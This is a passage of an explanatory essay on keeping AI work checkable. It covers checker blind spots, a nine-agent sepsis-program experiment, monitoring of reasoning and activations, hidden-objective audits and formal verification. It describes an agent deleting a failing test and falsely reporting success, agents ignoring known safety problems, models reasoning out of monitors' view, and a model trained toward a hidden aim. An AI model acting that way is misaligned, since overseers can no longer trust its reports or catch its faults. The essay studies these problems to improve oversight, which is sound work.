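The workplace cases suggest four ways these assumptions could fail. The standard the judge needs may be unwritten. Many people may have shared the checking, so nobody thinks to hand it over. An AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. And the judge's skill may depend on work that AI now does.

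### Two thousand errors

If an AI system makes 2,000 errors in a year, a second system that catches 90 percent of them misses 200. This assumes the second system is equally likely to catch every kind of error.

Now suppose the checker can't detect half of the 2,000 errors, perhaps because both systems were trained on the same faulty examples. It catches 900 of the 1,000 it can detect and none of the rest, so 1,100 escape. If the test contained only detectable errors, the checker's developer could honestly report that it catches 90 percent, although it catches only 45 percent of all errors.

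| Who checks | Errors that escape |
|---|---|
| One checker with no blind spot, which catches 90% | 200 |
| One checker that cannot see half the errors | 1,100 |
| The same checker and a copy of it | 1,010 at best |
| The same checker and a different one, which catches half of every kind | 550 |

A mediocre checker with different weaknesses prevents far more errors than a copy of the first checker, though a firm might add the copy because it scored well. The different checker would prevent more errors than the copy if it caught just 9 percent of those the first checker missed.

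The firm could look for a blind spot by auditing work that has already passed. If the year's work comes to 100,000 items, a random sample of 1,000 passed items would contain about 11 errors if the checker has the blind spot and about two if it does not. The auditor would need the ability to recognise those errors and evidence the checker did not use.

The chest-scan experiment gives some reason to choose a checker from another company, since a Claude model found the emergencies that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had left out. However, the Claude model had instructions to look for missing critical findings, and GPT-4o mini might have done well with those instructions too. The experiment therefore can't show whether the improvement came from changing the model or changing the instructions.

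### Nine agents and 28 patients with sepsis

Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of AI agents could behave worse than one agent working alone. A developer might expect a team to be safer if its agents check one another. *Aligning AI Teams*, by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), then looked for the reason teams could behave worse.

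In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient records were synthetic. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

No program could both catch 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program that caught 95 percent of them would have to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. To keep the average to $1,000, it could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the patients with sepsis. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

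Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task to a single agent and to a team of nine, and ran each setup about 30 times with each of five Claude models. In the team, a project manager split the program into eight parts and gave each part to a coder. The coders could not message one another.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, which means it missed about 17 more among 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 points with Opus 4.1, and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

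Another AI model read the transcripts of the agents' work. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and so discover that it was missing patients. When an agent on a team did discover this, it was less likely to attempt a fix, and more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, after studies of bystanders who each leave an emergency to somebody else.

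The single agent had tested the whole program as an ordinary part of building it. When the manager divided the work into eight parts, nobody was responsible for that test. The accounts clerk's check on odd payments could disappear in the same way, so this experiment is good evidence that the lesson about shared checking applies to AI agents. It also shows a risk of breaking a task into checkable parts, since eight coders can each do what they were asked and still produce a program that sends sick people home.

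Several obvious remedies did not reliably bring teams back to the single agent's level across the models. In some runs, agents reviewed one another's parts in three different arrangements, first without and then with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. In others, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, or had to report concerns to the project manager.

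A *safety lead* helped most. This was one coder who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. The role worked best with a safety document, in which the project manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the estimated gains over the ordinary team across all five models, and how much of each gain the agents' testing, discovering and fixing could explain.

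| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (possibly chance) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Document and lead | 32 points | 62% |

The safety document was a direct test of writing the standard down. It helped, apparently by making each coder more cautious, but it didn't lead agents to test the whole program more often. Someone still needs to be responsible for checking whether the finished work meets the written requirement.

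The safety lead's success is also evidence against a shared blind spot as the explanation here. The safety lead ran on the same model as the other agents, so that model could find the problem when the job was clearly assigned to it. A firm in this situation should change who is responsible before it pays for a different checker.

These results have limits. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. No program could meet both goals, and programs that caught more sepsis also spent more money, so the safety score partly measures which goal a team preferred. The evidence for the explanation was also weaker in a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 12 to 17 points with four of the models and by 3 with Mythos Preview, but the agents' testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap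 only with Opus 4.7.

In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals for clients whose requests ranged from managing a car plant's waste to evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an ethics lead who had authority over them wrote more ethical ones than the single agent. The gaps were smaller with most other models.

### Problems a model does not write down

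People who supervise an agent can also monitor how it reaches its answers. Suppose the agent writing the dose program cannot get one test to pass, deletes the test, and reports that every test passes. The manager sees nothing wrong with the report. But many models write out their reasoning as they work, and a monitor that reads it might find the decision to delete the test.

This works only if the model writes down what matters. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, while some experienced developers treat its plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. The problem may be getting worse. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found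 GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A monitor can instead examine a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus on fully explaining how models work, which has proved difficult. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety within 18 months. Tools that translate activations into ordinary text are proving more practical, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them on models in everyday use. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

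It is hard to know whether the translation is right. The accounts clerk could compare an invoice with an order and a delivery record, but nobody has a second record of what a model was "thinking". Researchers can get round this by planting something in a model and checking whether it is found. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 2025 to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Like planted invoices, these exercises test only for the kinds of problem somebody thought to plant.

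The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with limits that researchers don't understand well, and warns that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. Even if a monitor works and reports that the agent considered the deleted test unimportant, a person still has to know enough to decide whether the agent was right.

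### Will the judge stay good enough?

The people in Bowman's experiment needed to be good judges only while the experiment lasted. Gan and Gan point out that such experiments take people's ability to judge as given, whereas an organisation has to maintain that ability for years after AI has taken over the work through which people learned it, and a better checker gives the organisation less reason to maintain it.

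It is uncertain how much the loss of skill from relying on AI will matter for people who supervise advanced systems. Margondai and colleagues give a further reason to doubt the Polish colonoscopy result. Neither the number of growths found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. Calculators are a more encouraging precedent. Reviews covering 79 and 54 classroom studies found that students who used them got better at arithmetic and problem solving.

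But a student using a calculator still has to work out what to calculate, and a current AI system can do that too. If the manager asks an AI to write the program, choose the tests and summarise the results, she practises very little of what she needs to judge a debate about the program. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a reason AI might differ from calculators, but they don't claim that anyone has shown it does.

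Good judges may also be scarce even if none of them loses skill. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 59.8 percent more papers in 2025 than in 2024, and it more than doubled its number of reviewers. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help make decisions, grew by only 31.9 percent. Gan and Gan calculate that the load on each area chair rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. A developer can run as many AI critics and debaters as it can afford, but it will still need people to settle the disagreements.

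### The case that better AI will solve the problem

Many of the systems in the workplace cases, from MiDAS to Klarna's first assistant, are ones nobody would choose today, and models are still improving very fast. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Margondai and colleagues, using older results, put the doubling time at about seven months. They also listed solving the puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI-2 among the more durable human advantages, because AI systems scored under 5 percent on it in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anyone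 who plans to keep people for the tasks that AI can't do should expect there to be fewer of those tasks over time.

AI systems can also help correct other AI systems. Anthropic had Claude look for fixes for ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, and compared its methods with proposals from 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours each. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's existing score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favours Claude because it could test and revise its methods and the researchers could not. But its best methods also worked on tests Anthropic had held back and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so Claude had done more than learn to pass one test.

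The strongest evidence on this side comes from *formal verification*, which means mathematically proving that a program has a certain property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Formal verification used to be so slow that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

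The project started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. Even a 100-byte input has more possible versions than a 1 followed by 240 zeros, so a proof can cover every case while testing can't. The proofs apply to 239 test programs and to inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also assume that a mathematical model of the computer is accurate.

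People don't have to follow such a proof to rely on it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote about a billion lines for the project. At one line a second, a person would need nearly 32 years to read them, but a proof-checking program can confirm every step. The person still has to understand what the AI proved, but doesn't have to trust the AI or be as capable as it is, which is what scalable oversight is meant to achieve.

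### Who decides what to prove?

Suppose an AI system correctly proves that a firm's payment software will never pay the same invoice number twice. If a packaging wholesaler then reissues its invoices with an A added to each number, the software will pay them all again. Similarly, somebody could have proved that Robodebt correctly divided every annual income by 26, but that proof would not have shown that people earned the same amount every fortnight, as the scheme assumed.

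Specialists in formal verification make the same point about real software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer used Claude and formal methods to produce 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. It welcomes the result but argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells help with this, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) adds that some properties can't be stated in TLA+, a popular language for describing how a system should behave. Keles is very optimistic about verification, but says that hearing that a system is "formally verified" doesn't by itself give him much confidence in it.

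People often get the specification wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for AI systems that write code together with proofs. They found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted, were arguably wrong.

This result also supports the optimists, because Sosso and colleagues did the audit with agents built on three different companies' AI models. AI can evidently help find mistakes in what people have asked for. It is harder to resolve cases where two specifications express different but defensible readings of the same request. For example, the hospital might want a proof that the dose program never exceeds the maximum dose, which could mean the most a patient may take at once or the most in a day. The AI can prove either, and it can point out that the request is ambiguous. But a pharmacist should decide which limit to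 use, or whether the program needs both, and somebody has to make sure the question reaches her.

At present, the developer of a program will often choose the property to be proved, because they write the proof. For a dose program or a benefits system, people who understand the consequences of a mistake should approve that choice too. They don't need to read the proof, but they should see the property in plain language, with examples of what it allows.

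### Errors that become harder to see

Better models can make up for a poor checker. The AI system in the earlier example makes 2,000 errors, and its checker can't see half of them. If a new model makes only 200 errors and the checker still can't see half of them, 110 escape. That is fewer than the 200 that escaped from the old model when its checker had no blind spot. Where mistakes do little harm, a firm could reasonably leave the checker as it is.

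But the visible and invisible errors may not fall together. Suppose the developer uses the checker's verdicts to train the next model. The model learns to avoid the errors the checker catches and learns nothing about the others. Visible errors fall from 1,000 to 100, but there are still 1,000 invisible ones. The checker now catches 90 errors a year instead of 900, so the model looks ten times better, but the number of errors that escape has fallen only from 1,100 to 1,010.

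This worst case is invented, and training may well reduce both kinds of error. A developer can test whether it does by auditing the work with evidence not used in training. In the sepsis experiment, greater ability didn't reliably lead to better checking, since Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on one task and the smallest on another. An employer who moves to a stronger model should therefore retest the whole arrangement, including who is responsible for the finished work.

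### When there is nobody to rehire

A firm that cuts too many people can usually undo some of the damage. Ford could still find experienced engineers, and Commonwealth Bank cancelled its redundancies before the staff had left. If an AI system does work beyond any person's ability, there is no former employee to call and no record of how an expert used to check that work.

Sandwiching has the same limit, because it needs experts who know the right answers. Researchers can show that assisted non-experts match doctors on questions that doctors can answer. They have to assume that the method will still work on questions no doctor can answer, and they can't test that assumption in the same way. Some answers become clear later, such as whether a new drug works, and others are hard to find but easy to check. However, some work, such as a plan for reorganising a hospital, has faults that stay hidden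 for years and that no simple test can reveal. The experience of firms that rehired their experts offers little guidance for that kind of work.

It is easier to run experiments on AI than on a workplace. Commonwealth Bank can't cut the same 45 jobs 30 times, with different checks each time. Srinivasan and colleagues could do roughly that with AI agents, changing one thing at a time, so they learned more about why checking failed than any of the corporate cases shows. But they could measure the 59-point gap only because they knew which 28 patients had sepsis.
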